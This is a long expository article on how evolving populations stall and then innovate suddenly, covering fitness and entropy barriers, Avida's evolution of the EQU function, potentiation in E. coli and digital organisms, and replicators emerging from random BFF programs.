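Without selection or inheritance, a program that drew 250 random strings per generation would need about 4.3 million generations on average to find the best one. Selection speeds up the search by preserving finished blocks, but it doesn't guide the search toward completing the next one.

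Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call an innovation "the dynamical analogue of a phase transition". Before it, all the wrong settings of a block are equivalent. Afterwards, the population keeps the right setting, and describing the population takes one more number, the share of individuals with that setting. But, as in Adami's runs, no control parameter changes along the way, and the steps disappear in larger systems rather than sharpening. In a population larger than the number of possible genotypes, about a billion here, practically every genotype is present at the start, and average fitness rises smoothly within a few generations. The stalls occur because real populations can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible genotypes.

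A population may also have several ways out of an epoch. In another of their examples, setting the first five of 15 bits to either all ones or all zeros raises fitness. One setting leads to two further innovations and the other to three, each using different bits. Going back would mean losing the fitness already gained, so the portal the population finds first probably determines what follows. This is consistent with Adami's observation that runs with different random seeds seldom ended with similar programs.

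### Fitness barriers and entropy barriers

*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) compares two barriers that can stall a population. A population on a fitness peak faces a fitness barrier, because a lineage has to pass through worse genotypes to reach a better one. If the population is instead spread across a large neutral set, where all genotypes are equally fit, it faces an entropy barrier. A lineage can then reach a better genotype without losing fitness, but it has to search the set for a rare exit.

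Their simplest model of a fitness barrier has one peak genotype, which is σ times as fit as the genotypes around it, and a portal *w* mutations away. They call σ the barrier's height and *w* its width. Individuals on the peak constantly produce mutants in the valley, but these compete with the fitter individuals still on the peak, and their lineages last only about 1/ln σ generations. A particular bit therefore has a chance of about μ/ln σ of mutating before the lineage dies out. A lineage that starts one mutation from the peak needs *w* − 1 more of these, which gives the approximate scaling

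crossing time ∝ (1 / (*w*! *M* μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(*w* − 1),

where *M* is the population size and *w*! counts the orders in which the mutations can occur. With a mutation rate of 0.005, the formula gives the following times, relative to the easiest case.

| Width of barrier | Peak twice as fit as valley | Peak four times as fit as valley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mutations | 1 | 2 |
| 3 mutations | 46 | 185 |
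| 4 mutations | 1,600 | 12,800 |

Widening the barrier by one mutation lengthens the crossing time far more than doubling its height, which is the peak's fitness advantage over the valley. Crossing time grows a little more slowly than exponentially with width, and only as a power of the logarithm of height. Even an infinitely high barrier has a finite crossing time, because all *w* mutations needed to cross it can occur at once in a single copy. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran 250 simulations at each setting, and their full theory predicted the average crossing times well except when the peak was only slightly fitter than the valley.

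They could derive only a rough estimate for an entropy barrier. A population searching a neutral set of 2^L genotypes for one portal needs about 2^L / (*M* L μ) generations. In their simulations, doubling the population size *M* shortened the search by about 40%, less than the 50% this formula implies, while doubling the mutation rate μ shortened it by about 60%. Members of a population are close relatives, so many of the extra individuals repeat existing genotypes. A higher mutation rate also spreads the relatives out.

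To compare the barriers directly, they evolved populations of 500 on a task with ten blocks of five bits. In one version, the population could complete each block through neutral changes alone. In the other, it had to cross a fitness valley two mutations wide before each improvement, which made the epochs 50 to 250 times as long. To get similar waits without a valley, they had to lengthen the blocks from five bits to 12, which gives 128 times as many settings to search. The gap widens at lower mutation rates. At a rate of one in a million, they estimate that a population would explore about a billion neutral genotypes in the time it takes to cross a valley three mutations wide and only 1% less fit.

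A stalled population is therefore most likely to escape along a neutral path if there is one, and otherwise across the narrowest valley. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* finds that populations cross valleys faster when individuals with the same genotype differ in fitness and these differences last for several generations, because selection against the intermediate genotypes is then weaker. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* finds that crossing is extremely rare when mutations spread through the population one at a time, and easier when the population already contains many genotypes.

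### Why the comparison with an energy barrier misleads

Biologists have often compared a population on a peak to a physical particle trapped in a hollow, which random knocks occasionally push over the surrounding ridge. The particle's average waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the ridge but hardly depends on the ridge's width. Random knocks are unlikely to push the particle up a steep slope, but if it reaches a flat top, it can wander across fairly easily.

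In a population, one mutation in one individual is enough to reach the bottom of a deep valley. Surviving there is harder, because the mutant's descendants compete in every generation with the fitter individuals on the peak. They must survive longer to cross a wider valley, so a valley's width matters more than its depth.

The comparison is also misleading about population size. Models that treat the whole population as one particle predict that crossing time grows exponentially with the number of individuals. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's model, only one lineage has to cross, and a larger population has more lineages entering the valley, so crossing time is roughly inversely proportional to population size. The particle models are right only in a narrow range around the error threshold, where selection is barely strong enough to keep the peak occupied. There, the population can lose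 the peak by chance before any lineage has crossed, and the whole population then wanders through the valley.

The physical picture does fit some search algorithms that keep only one current solution. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm that rejects every worse solution with two that sometimes accept one. The first must cross a whole valley of worse solutions in a single mutation, so its search time grows exponentially with the valley's length. The other two can cross in several steps, so their search time depends mainly on the valley's depth. Once such an algorithm accepts a worse solution, no fitter solution remains to compete with it.

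How much accepting worse solutions helps depends on the valley. Oliveto and colleagues built their valley as a path on which a mutation is equally likely to lead forwards or backwards. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) analyses a valley in which most mutations near the goal lead away from it. Jumping across this valley takes time of order *n*^*d*, where *n* is the length of the string in bits and *d* is the width of the valley in bits, and accepting worse solutions made the search only slightly faster.

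### Why the date of an innovation is hard to predict

While a population remains in an epoch, its mix of fitness values stays roughly constant, and van Nimwegen and Crutchfield treat the chance of finding a portal in each generation as constant too. If that chance is *p*, the probability that the epoch is still going after *t* generations is

(1 − *p*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*pt*).

Waiting times then follow an almost exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation about as large as the mean.

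We can estimate *p* for the last epoch of the 30-bit run. At any time, about 200 of the 250 strings have two correct blocks. If their unfinished blocks covered the 1,023 wrong settings evenly, the population would produce the best string about once every 100 generations. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's formula for the survival of a new mutant implies that about 43% of these mutants would die out by chance before spreading. The best string would therefore appear and spread about once every 180 generations, or somewhat less often because related strings share genotypes.

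If the mean wait is 180 generations, 5% of runs would succeed within about nine generations, half within 125, and 5% would need more than 540. A population that has gone 500 generations without the innovation still needs another 180 on average. A long stall therefore doesn't mean that an innovation is due. If the experimenter is unsure of *p*, a long stall is a reason to suspect that *p* is low.

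Researchers can estimate the rate by repeating the run. The average wait has a standard error of about 20% over 25 runs and about 10% over 100 runs. A single run gives a much less precise estimate, since a wait of 100 generations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true mean anywhere from 27 to nearly 4,000. Even someone who knew the rate exactly could not predict when the next run would succeed, because the longest 5% of waits are nearly 60 times as long as the shortest 5%. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's plots of average epoch length still show visible scatter, although each is based on 150 or 250 runs.

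The total time for several epochs is easier to predict than the length of a single epoch. If ten epochs have independent waits with the same average, the standard deviation of their total is about a third of its mean. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, one run on a similar block-by-block task reached the best genotype after about 30,000 evaluations, compared with an average of about 50,000.

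Splitting a population into isolated groups can shorten the wait for an improvement. If ten groups each have the same constant chance of success, the first success takes, on average, a tenth as long as it would in any one group. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows that under some conditions a subdivided population crosses a fitness valley or plateau as fast as its fastest group. The gain is significant only if mutations take over one after another within each group.

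An easier improvement may also come first and prevent the better one. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) modelled a choice between one immediately useful mutation and a valley that leads to a higher peak, assuming that taking either route rules out the other. If the rates of success are constant and the new types spread quickly, a valley route with a tenth of the easy route's rate has a 1 in 11 chance of succeeding first.

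Researchers found that medium-sized populations were the most likely to take the easy route, which avoids harmful mutations. In a small population, a harmful first mutation can spread to everyone by chance. In a large one, the second mutation can occur while the first is still rare.

The assumption of a constant rate does not always hold. Just after a takeover, the population descends from one recent ancestor and occupies a small part of the new neutral set, so the chance of a discovery may be unusually high or low. Ochs and Desai's version of the assumption fails when population size times mutation rate exceeds one, because the first mutation towards the valley then appears in practically every generation. A neutral mutation can also raise the rate partway through an epoch by bringing a portal closer, with no change in fitness to reveal it.

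### When progress is smooth

Suppose the 30-bit strings earned a point for every correct bit instead of every correct block. A random string has about 15 wrong bits, so about 19 of the 250 copies made in the first generation would correct one of them (250 × 15 × 0.005). Each correction raises fitness by only about a fifteenth, and a single variant with that advantage needs about 85 generations to reach half the population. By then many other improvements are also spreading, so average fitness rises without epochs.

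This suggests a test that compares the average wait for a successful discovery with how long a takeover lasts. Progress comes in steps when the wait is much longer, as with the third block (180 generations against about 16). If the wait is much shorter, improvements overlap and the curve is smooth.

Smooth progress can also turn into a stall. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) observes that when each bit contributes separately to the score, improvements are easy to find far from the optimum but get rarer as fewer wrong bits remain. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) discusses tasks in which a string can improve bit by bit until only *k* bits are wrong, and then has to correct all of them at once. A simple algorithm that keeps one string of *n* bits needs time of order *n*^*k*. For 100 bits, it would take roughly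 a thousand attempts when *k* is 1, but about 2.7 million for the final jump alone when *k* is 3.

A score that averages many skills can be smooth even if each skill arrives suddenly. Suppose a population can gain 100 skills, each worth one point, and has an independent 1% chance of gaining each one per generation. The expected score after *t* generations is 100 × (1 − 0.99^*t*), or about 63 after 100 generations. A single run would typically differ from that by about five points. With three skills worth 33 points each, the same process would produce flat stretches separated by large jumps.

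The smooth curve depends on the skills being independent and having similar weights. If 40 of the 100 skills require opening a file, learning to open one could add 40 points within a few generations. The average also hides jumps in individual skills, so an experimenter has to record each skill separately to find them. Averaging over runs hides jumps too, as it did for the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained with different seeds. The share of 30-bit runs that have found the best string rises smoothly over time, even though each run finds it in a single generation.

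A population is likely to stall and then improve suddenly when an agent needs several changes together before its score improves, especially if the partly changed versions do worse. A small population or a low mutation rate makes this pattern more likely, because both lengthen the search. So does a score that depends on a few skills, or on many skills with a shared prerequisite. Progress is likely to be smooth when most useful changes raise the score on their own, or when the score adds up many unrelated skills.

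It is often unclear which of these conditions a real task meets. A companion paper, also called *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, presents its description of general search problems as neutral sets joined by portals as an assumption. Its test functions are simple enough to analyse mathematically, but someone evolving an agent rarely knows in advance which changes have to occur together.

The scoring method can also create a neutral set, as all-or-nothing scoring does among weak agents on the earlier ten-step task. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen point out that noisy scores have a similar effect, because selection can't reliably separate agents whose average fitness is nearly equal. Partial credit or more test runs per agent might therefore turn a long stall into gradual progress, without changing the agents or how they vary.

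## How a complex ability is prepared before it appears

In the 30-bit run, the population found each block's ten correct bits by drift, but a useful ability may need dozens of instructions in the right places. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida's self-copying programs to study how evolution produces such abilities. They found that a complex ability could appear with a single mutation, although most of the instructions it depended on had accumulated over many earlier mutations.

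### Nine logic functions

Each population began as 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. When a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another of the 26 that Avida allows. Each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A new program replaced its parent or one of eight neighbours, which kept the population size constant. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, or about 16,000 generations of the original program. In one update, programs executed an average of 30 instructions each.

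Programs could earn extra processing time by reading 32-bit numbers and writing the correct result of any of nine logic functions. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performed logic. It compared two numbers bit by bit and gave 0 where both bits were 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program had to build the other functions by combining nand operations with instructions that read, moved and wrote numbers. The reward for a function doubled with each additional nand operation it required at minimum.

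| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Processing speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. A program gets each reward only once in its life, and only if all 32 bits of its answer are right.

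EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest of the nine functions. It gives 1 wherever two numbers have the same bit and 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write has 19 instructions and cannot copy itself. There are about 8 × 10^26 possible sequences of that length, and a population tested only about 12 million genotypes during a run. Many longer programs also perform EQU, which improves the odds of finding one. But no single mutation to the original program could produce even the easiest function.

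Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, and a shortage of attempts doesn't explain this. They had smaller genomes and shorter generations, so they tested more genotypes than the populations rewarded for every function, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Zero successes in 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but not with one near the other group's 46%.

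### One lineage's route to EQU

Avida can record every ancestor of every program. In one of the 23 successful populations, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common program at the end of the run back to the start. The lineage had 344 steps, each a birth in which the offspring's genotype differed from its parent's. EQU first appeared at step 111, which occurred about a quarter of the way through the run.

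Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the 45 helpful steps added a logic function that the parent lacked, and in six of these the program lost a simpler function as it gained a harder one. Helpful mutations are much rarer among all mutations. They are common here because this lineage won, and selection had removed most of the others.

The researchers tested which instructions EQU depended on by taking the first program that could perform it and replacing each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with a blank. Replacing any one of 35 instructions left the program unable to perform EQU. Simpler functions also needed 22 of these instructions. Eight of the 35 came unchanged from the original program. The other 27 had evolved since, and 26 of them were in place before any program in the lineage could perform EQU.

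A test for EQU would therefore have shown complete failure at step 110 and complete success at step 111. The number of necessary instructions in place grew over the whole period, but they can be counted only in hindsight. At step 100, nobody could have known that those instructions would later be used to perform EQU, because they were there for other reasons, such as performing simpler functions.

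Step 110 was one of the most harmful mutations in the lineage. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, and one of them then produced the mutation that gave rise to EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first EQU program, and EQU disappeared.

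The lineage had thus crossed a fitness valley two mutations wide, the narrowest kind. The second mutation also removed the program's ability to perform AND, but it spread because the reward for EQU was larger. Losing AND divided the processing speed by 4 and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, so the program ran eight times as fast as its parent. It ran four times as fast as the program before the valley, which could still perform NAND. If EQU had earned only the same reward as NOT, the second mutation would have halved the program's speed, and selection would probably have removed it.

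### Many routes to the same function

The other successful populations took very different routes. EQU first appeared anywhere from step 51 to step 721, although 16 well-chosen mutations to the original program would have been enough. The last step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. The median program needed at least 28 instructions to perform EQU. The true number could be higher because removing instructions one at a time doesn't detect those for which the program has a backup.

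Immediately before EQU appeared, the parent programs could perform four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one parent, so no single one was necessary for EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

The researchers tested this more directly with the 360 populations in the middle row of the table. They removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, which gave 36 different environments, and ran ten populations in each. In each environment, at least one of the ten populations evolved EQU. The overall share that evolved it was lower than when all nine functions were rewarded, but the difference could be due to chance. Ten populations per environment are too few to show which rewards helped most.

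Ofria argues in *The Evolution of Biological Complexity in Digital Organisms* that a complex trait can be likely to evolve only if many routes lead to it. The results fit this view, since any one of the 23 routes was extremely unlikely in advance, but nearly half the populations evolved the trait by one of them.

### Measuring the information behind a trait

Counting necessary instructions gives each one the same weight, although some sites work with any of several instructions and others with only one. *On the gradual evolution of complexity and the sudden emergence* (Ofria, Huang and Torng, 2008) contrasts the gradual growth of complexity with the sudden appearance of complex features. In *Analyzing Biological Complexity with Digital Organisms*, Huang (2005) measured both in Avida by estimating how much information a genome holds about its environment.

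The method takes one site in a program at a time, tries each of the 26 instructions there, and measures the fitness of each resulting program. It then calculates how common each instruction would become in a very large population in which only that site could mutate. Once the population has settled, the share p_j of programs with instruction j satisfies

p_j = (1 − μ) p_j w_j / w̄ + μ / 26,

where w_j is the fitness of a program with that instruction, w̄ is the average fitness and μ is the mutation rate. The first term counts accurate copies, and the second counts mutants that happen to receive instruction j. The information at the site is

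1 + Σ p_j log₂₆ p_j,

and the total for the genome is the sum over all its sites.

If every alternative instruction is lethal, nearly the whole population has the original, and the site holds about 1 unit of information. If all 26 instructions work equally well, it holds none. If two work equally well and the rest are lethal, it holds about 0.79. Huang treated any instruction that would improve the program as neutral, because the genome does not yet contain that improvement.

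Measuring the same program under different rewards separates the information it uses for EQU from the rest. Removing the EQU reward shows how much information the program uses only for EQU. Comparing a world that rewards only EQU with one that rewards nothing shows how much it uses for EQU in total, including information shared with other functions.

Huang ran 50 new populations with all nine functions rewarded, and 24 evolved EQU. When it first appeared, EQU used 26.8 units of information on average. Functions that the program still performed also used 19.4 of these units, or 72%. Huang attributes another 5.9 units to functions that the program lost at that moment. Only 1.5 units, or 6%, were a net addition to the genome. In three of the 24 populations, the genome's total information fell when EQU appeared, because the lost functions had used more information than EQU added.

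This supports the conclusion from the single lineage, but the 5.9 units come from a subtraction. The result would be the same if the program had lost that information and EQU had used instructions that were idle until then. A mutation that is neutral now but essential for EQU later counts as zero information until EQU appears, so this measure may have missed some of the preparation. The method also tests one site at a time, so it misses interactions between sites.

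Huang also measured how much information single mutations add. At each of three points in the runs, she mutated 2,000 randomly chosen programs from each of the 50 populations and measured their information before and after. At the two earlier points, the number of helpful mutations fell exponentially with the amount of information they added. Single mutations rarely added even half the information EQU needs. Adami expected steps in fitness, rather than information, to follow a power law, which allows many more very large steps than an exponential does. A step in fitness can be large even when it adds little information. Gaining EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32 while adding 1.5 units of information on average.

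### Citrate-using bacteria

Biologists call a genetic change potentiating if it makes a later ability easier to evolve without producing it. The best-known example comes from living bacteria. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988. Researchers move the bacteria into fresh broth every day. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the experiment has run for more than 70,000 generations.

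The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which they can't eat when oxygen is present. This inability is one of the traits that define the species (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). After 15 years, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen, and the citrate-eaters came to dominate it. It was still the only population to have done so after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). Lenski had at first thought that all the populations were following much the same path, but this event changed his mind, according to Minnich and Hovde (2025) in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

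There are two possible explanations for why only one of 12 populations evolved the ability. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare and equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made the ability easier to reach. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) could distinguish between these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* because the laboratory had frozen samples of the population throughout its history. They revived bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. If the rate had been constant, bacteria from early samples would have had about the same chance of evolving the ability as those from later ones.

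As Ferguson and Ofria (2023) summarise in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, citrate use evolved again in some restarts from later dates but in none from earlier dates. This is good evidence of potentiation, and later genetic work by Blount's group identified specific mutations involved. But Leon and colleagues say the full set of genetic and ecological events that prepared the way remains unknown. They argue that the population also had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided.

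Average fitness in the same experiment, measured by competition against the ancestor, has risen fairly smoothly, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The rise is smooth because it combines many small improvements, mostly in how well the bacteria grow on glucose, and averaging over populations smooths it further. Extrapolating this trend would not have predicted citrate use.

### Potentiation measured mutation by mutation

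Ferguson and Ofria used Avida to measure potentiation far more finely than is practical with bacteria. Their programs had to follow a path, reading a cue at each point to choose a direction. The cues for left and right were random numbers assigned at birth, so a program could not inherit them and had to learn them during its life. Only 16 of 200 populations (8%) ended with programs that learned the cues.

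For four successful lineages, the researchers restarted evolution from ancestors at different points in the lineage, usually with 50 new populations for each ancestor. An ancestor's potentiation is the share of these populations that evolved learning. In one lineage, potentiation stayed around 8% at first, then rose to 20% at step 400, 44% at step 450 and 84% by step 500, before learning appeared at step 537.

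The researchers then tested every step within the period of fastest growth and found single mutations that raised the chance of success by 25 percentage points or more. These mutations had no common effect on fitness when they arose, so the score gave no obvious sign of them. This complicates the picture of gradual preparation from EQU, because the probability of reaching an ability can itself jump well before the ability appears.

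Fifty restarts give a standard error of up to seven percentage points, which is small compared with the largest rises but not with minor ones. Ferguson and Ofria also chose unusually short successful lineages to save computing time, so sudden potentiation may be less common in other lineages. Each restart lasted only as long as the original run had left, so the chance of success rose even though later ancestors had less time to evolve learning, which makes the rise more impressive.

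### Parasites

The experimenters set the rewards for logic functions simpler than EQU, but interactions between programs can also favour new functions. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, gave programs the same resource for performing any of the nine logic functions, with no bonus for harder ones. They added parasites, which were also self-copying programs, to half of the 100 populations. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and then took 80% of the host's processing time.

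Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Complexity, measured by the number of nand operations in a host's hardest function, rose slightly even without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this as a random walk that starts at the lower limit of complexity. The first hosts performed only NOT, one of the two easiest functions, and a host that performed no function could not reproduce. Chance could therefore make hosts more complex but not less. The populations without parasites show how much of the increase would happen even if complexity gave hosts no benefit.

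A host can escape infection by switching to a function that local parasites don't perform. The parasites often performed four or five functions at once, so hosts could escape only by switching to harder ones. If parasites had lost their old functions as they gained new ones, hosts could have switched back and forth between two easy functions forever. When the researchers repeatedly picked a single resistant host and a single parasite able to infect it, instead of letting whole populations evolve, host complexity was no higher than without parasites. This supports their explanation that a varied parasite population prevents hosts from escaping through easy functions.

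Parasites also changed which mutations were possible. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Most of these hosts still performed one function at a time, so testing their current abilities would not have revealed how easily their descendants could change.

Zaman and colleagues also exposed hosts to parasites that could not evolve in response to them. They either fixed the mix of parasites at its state halfway through an earlier run or replayed the changes recorded in that run. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replayed populations, compared with 12 of the original 50, so some of the difference between replayed and original populations may come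 from the lack of parasites rather than from their failure to respond.

### Population size

LaBar and Adami, in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, removed the idle instructions from Avida's usual starting program, leaving a program of 15 instructions. A program this short has almost no room for new functions, so its descendants first had to grow. The researchers ran 100 populations at each of several sizes for 250,000 generations, with all nine functions rewarded.

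| Programs in population | Median number of functions evolved | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 47 of 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 of 100 |
| 30 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

Genomes grew in different ways in small and large populations. In a population of ten, a slightly harmful insertion could spread by chance, and later mutations sometimes turned the extra instructions into something useful. In large populations, growth came mostly from rare insertions that helped immediately, some of which occurred because so many copies were made. Populations in between had neither advantage. In Ochs and Desai's model, medium-sized populations were also at a disadvantage in reaching the higher peak, although the mechanism was different.

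The medians exclude populations that died out, which makes the smallest populations look better than they were. A median of four among 53 survivors shows only that at least 27 of the original 100 populations reached four functions. The small populations' advantage also depended on how mutation worked. Longer genomes get more mutations per copy, and when LaBar and Adami held that number constant, the median for populations of ten fell from four to two, though none died out. When they made deletions nine times as common as insertions, the small populations lost their advantage. An experimenter who evolves agents in very small populations therefore can't assume that chance will help.

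### Did the experimenters build the staircase?

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that programs could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Darwin claimed that complex features arise by modifying structures that already serve some purpose, and EQU never evolved when the simpler functions brought no benefit.

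This is good evidence that random mutation and selection can produce a function that depends on dozens of instructions, but it doesn't show how often useful intermediate steps exist in other tasks. The 36 environments show that EQU didn't depend on one particular set of rewarded steps, but each still rewarded at least six of the eight simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues didn't test environments that rewarded only one to five of them, so we don't know how many rewards can be removed before EQU rarely evolves. Zaman and colleagues found that parasites removed the need for rewards that rise with complexity, but their hosts could still support themselves with any of the simpler functions.

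The most direct lesson for someone designing a fitness test is to reward simpler abilities that share some parts with the target. This differs from partial credit for the target. Programs were rewarded for performing a complete and correct AND, whether or not this brought them closer to EQU. Rewarding several such abilities is safer than rewarding one chosen path, since successful lineages often skipped a given function. The reward for the target must also be larger than the rewards a program loses in gaining it, because in 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one other function.

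A score of zero on the target is weak evidence of how close a population is to reaching it. Programs one mutation away from EQU scored zero on the EQU test, just as the original program did. To detect preparation, an experimenter has to examine what single mutations to the current agents would produce, or restart evolution from saved ancestors.

An ability may still evolve when it is left out of the score. Without a reward for EQU, the mutation that produced it would have been harmful in 20 of the 23 populations, and selection would have tended to remove it. In the other three, the mutation brought enough other benefits that selection would have favoured it anyway.

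## The appearance of self-copying programs in random code

Runs in Tierra and Avida usually begin with a self-copying program written by a researcher. Selection can't explain where such a program comes from, since it acts only on things that already reproduce. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random code instead, and self-copying programs often took over suddenly. Researchers who re-examined the system in 2026 found that the first self-copying program appeared at a different time from this dramatic change, even though the change looks like a jump from no ability at all to the one ability that evolution depends on.

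### A soup of random programs

The experiment starts with 2^17 (131,072) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The researchers call this population a soup. The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. The language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Its instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Code and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner.

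The system has no fitness function and no command that copies a whole program, so a program multiplies only if it writes its own bytes over its partner's when it runs. Such a program, called a replicator, can be as simple as a loop that copies one byte, moves both pointers forward and starts again.

In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes a version of BFF in which only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest do nothing. A random program contains fewer than two instructions on average, so at first a typical interaction carries out only a couple of operations. Once replicators have spread, each interaction carries out hundreds or thousands.

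In *Computational Life*, 40% of 1,000 runs went through this change, which the paper calls a state transition, within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interactions. If the chance of a transition were the same in every round, the average wait would be about 31,000 rounds, so many of the other 600 runs may have stopped too early to show one.

### Two ways to detect a takeover

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues needed a way to notice replicators without knowing in advance what they would look like. Their first detector, high-order entropy, compares two measures of how varied the soup is. Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs:

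H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of bytes with value i. The compressed size, in bits per byte, also depends on the order of the bytes, because a compression program can store a repeated pattern once and refer back to it. High-order entropy is the Shannon entropy per byte minus the compressed size per byte.

A toy example with eight letters, A to H, shows how this works. Each sequence has 8,000 letters, and all values are in bits per letter.

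| Sequence | Shannon entropy | Best compressed size | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| CAHFBEGD, 1,000 times | 3 | Less than 0.01 | Almost 3 |
| A, 8,000 times | 0 | Less than 0.01 | About 0 |

In the random sequence, each of the eight letters is equally likely, so each takes three bits to store, and no compression program can do better on average. The repeated string contains the same letters in the same proportions, but "write CAHFBEGD 1,000 times" describes all of it. The last row shows why compressed size alone isn't enough. A soup of only zeros would compress extremely well, but its high-order entropy would be about zero because its bytes don't vary.

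A soup of random bytes likewise scores about 8 − 8 = 0. A soup filled with copies of a single 64-byte program contains at most 64 different byte values, so its score can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6.

A high score doesn't show what produced the order. Copies of a useless string would score as high as copies of a working replicator, and so would 1,000 As followed by 1,000 Bs and so on. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to assess the complexity of programs that can steal energy from each other. It found that replicators were more complex by this measure when programs interacted only with their neighbours. But the programs in these populations were also more alike, which by itself makes a population easier to compress. A higher score therefore doesn't show that individual programs had become more complex.

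Tracer tokens, the other detector, track ancestry directly. Each byte in the starting soup gets a unique tag, which programs copy along with the byte. The tags therefore distinguish copies of one original byte from bytes that have the same value but arose independently. The soup starts with 8,388,608 different tags. If one replicator's copies filled it completely, at most 64 tags would remain, apart from any that later mutations introduced.

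Tracer tokens are better evidence of copying than high-order entropy, because code that matches by coincidence isn't counted as copied. But a single replicator among 131,072 programs barely changes the number of tags or the compressed size of the soup, so both methods can detect a takeover but not when the first replicator appeared.

### Testing each program separately

In *BFF*, a team that included two of the original authors later tested whether individual programs copy themselves (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They place a program in front of 64 random bytes and run the pair. They then place whatever is now in the second half in front of new random bytes and run it again, for five runs in all. They repeat this chain nine times with different random bytes. A program's score is the number of positions, out of 64, at which at least three chains end in agreement, and a program that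 scores 48 or more counts as a replicator.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but any value above about 20 gave similar results. The test allows a few bytes to differ because a replicator can work without copying every byte. It doesn't detect programs that copy themselves into a shifted position, so "first replicator" here means the first program that reliably copies itself without a shift.

Knierim and colleagues used the test to compare the interacting soup with a null model in which the computer generates random programs that never interact. They also varied how often each byte value occurred in the random programs.

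| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Random, half the bytes either instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |

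Interaction helped compared with uniform random sampling, but making half the bytes instructions helped much more, and this requires no knowledge of what a replicator looks like. The most successful distribution does use such knowledge. The value 64 makes it easier for the two pointers to start 64 positions apart, at matching places in the two programs, so a replicator doesn't have to line them up first.

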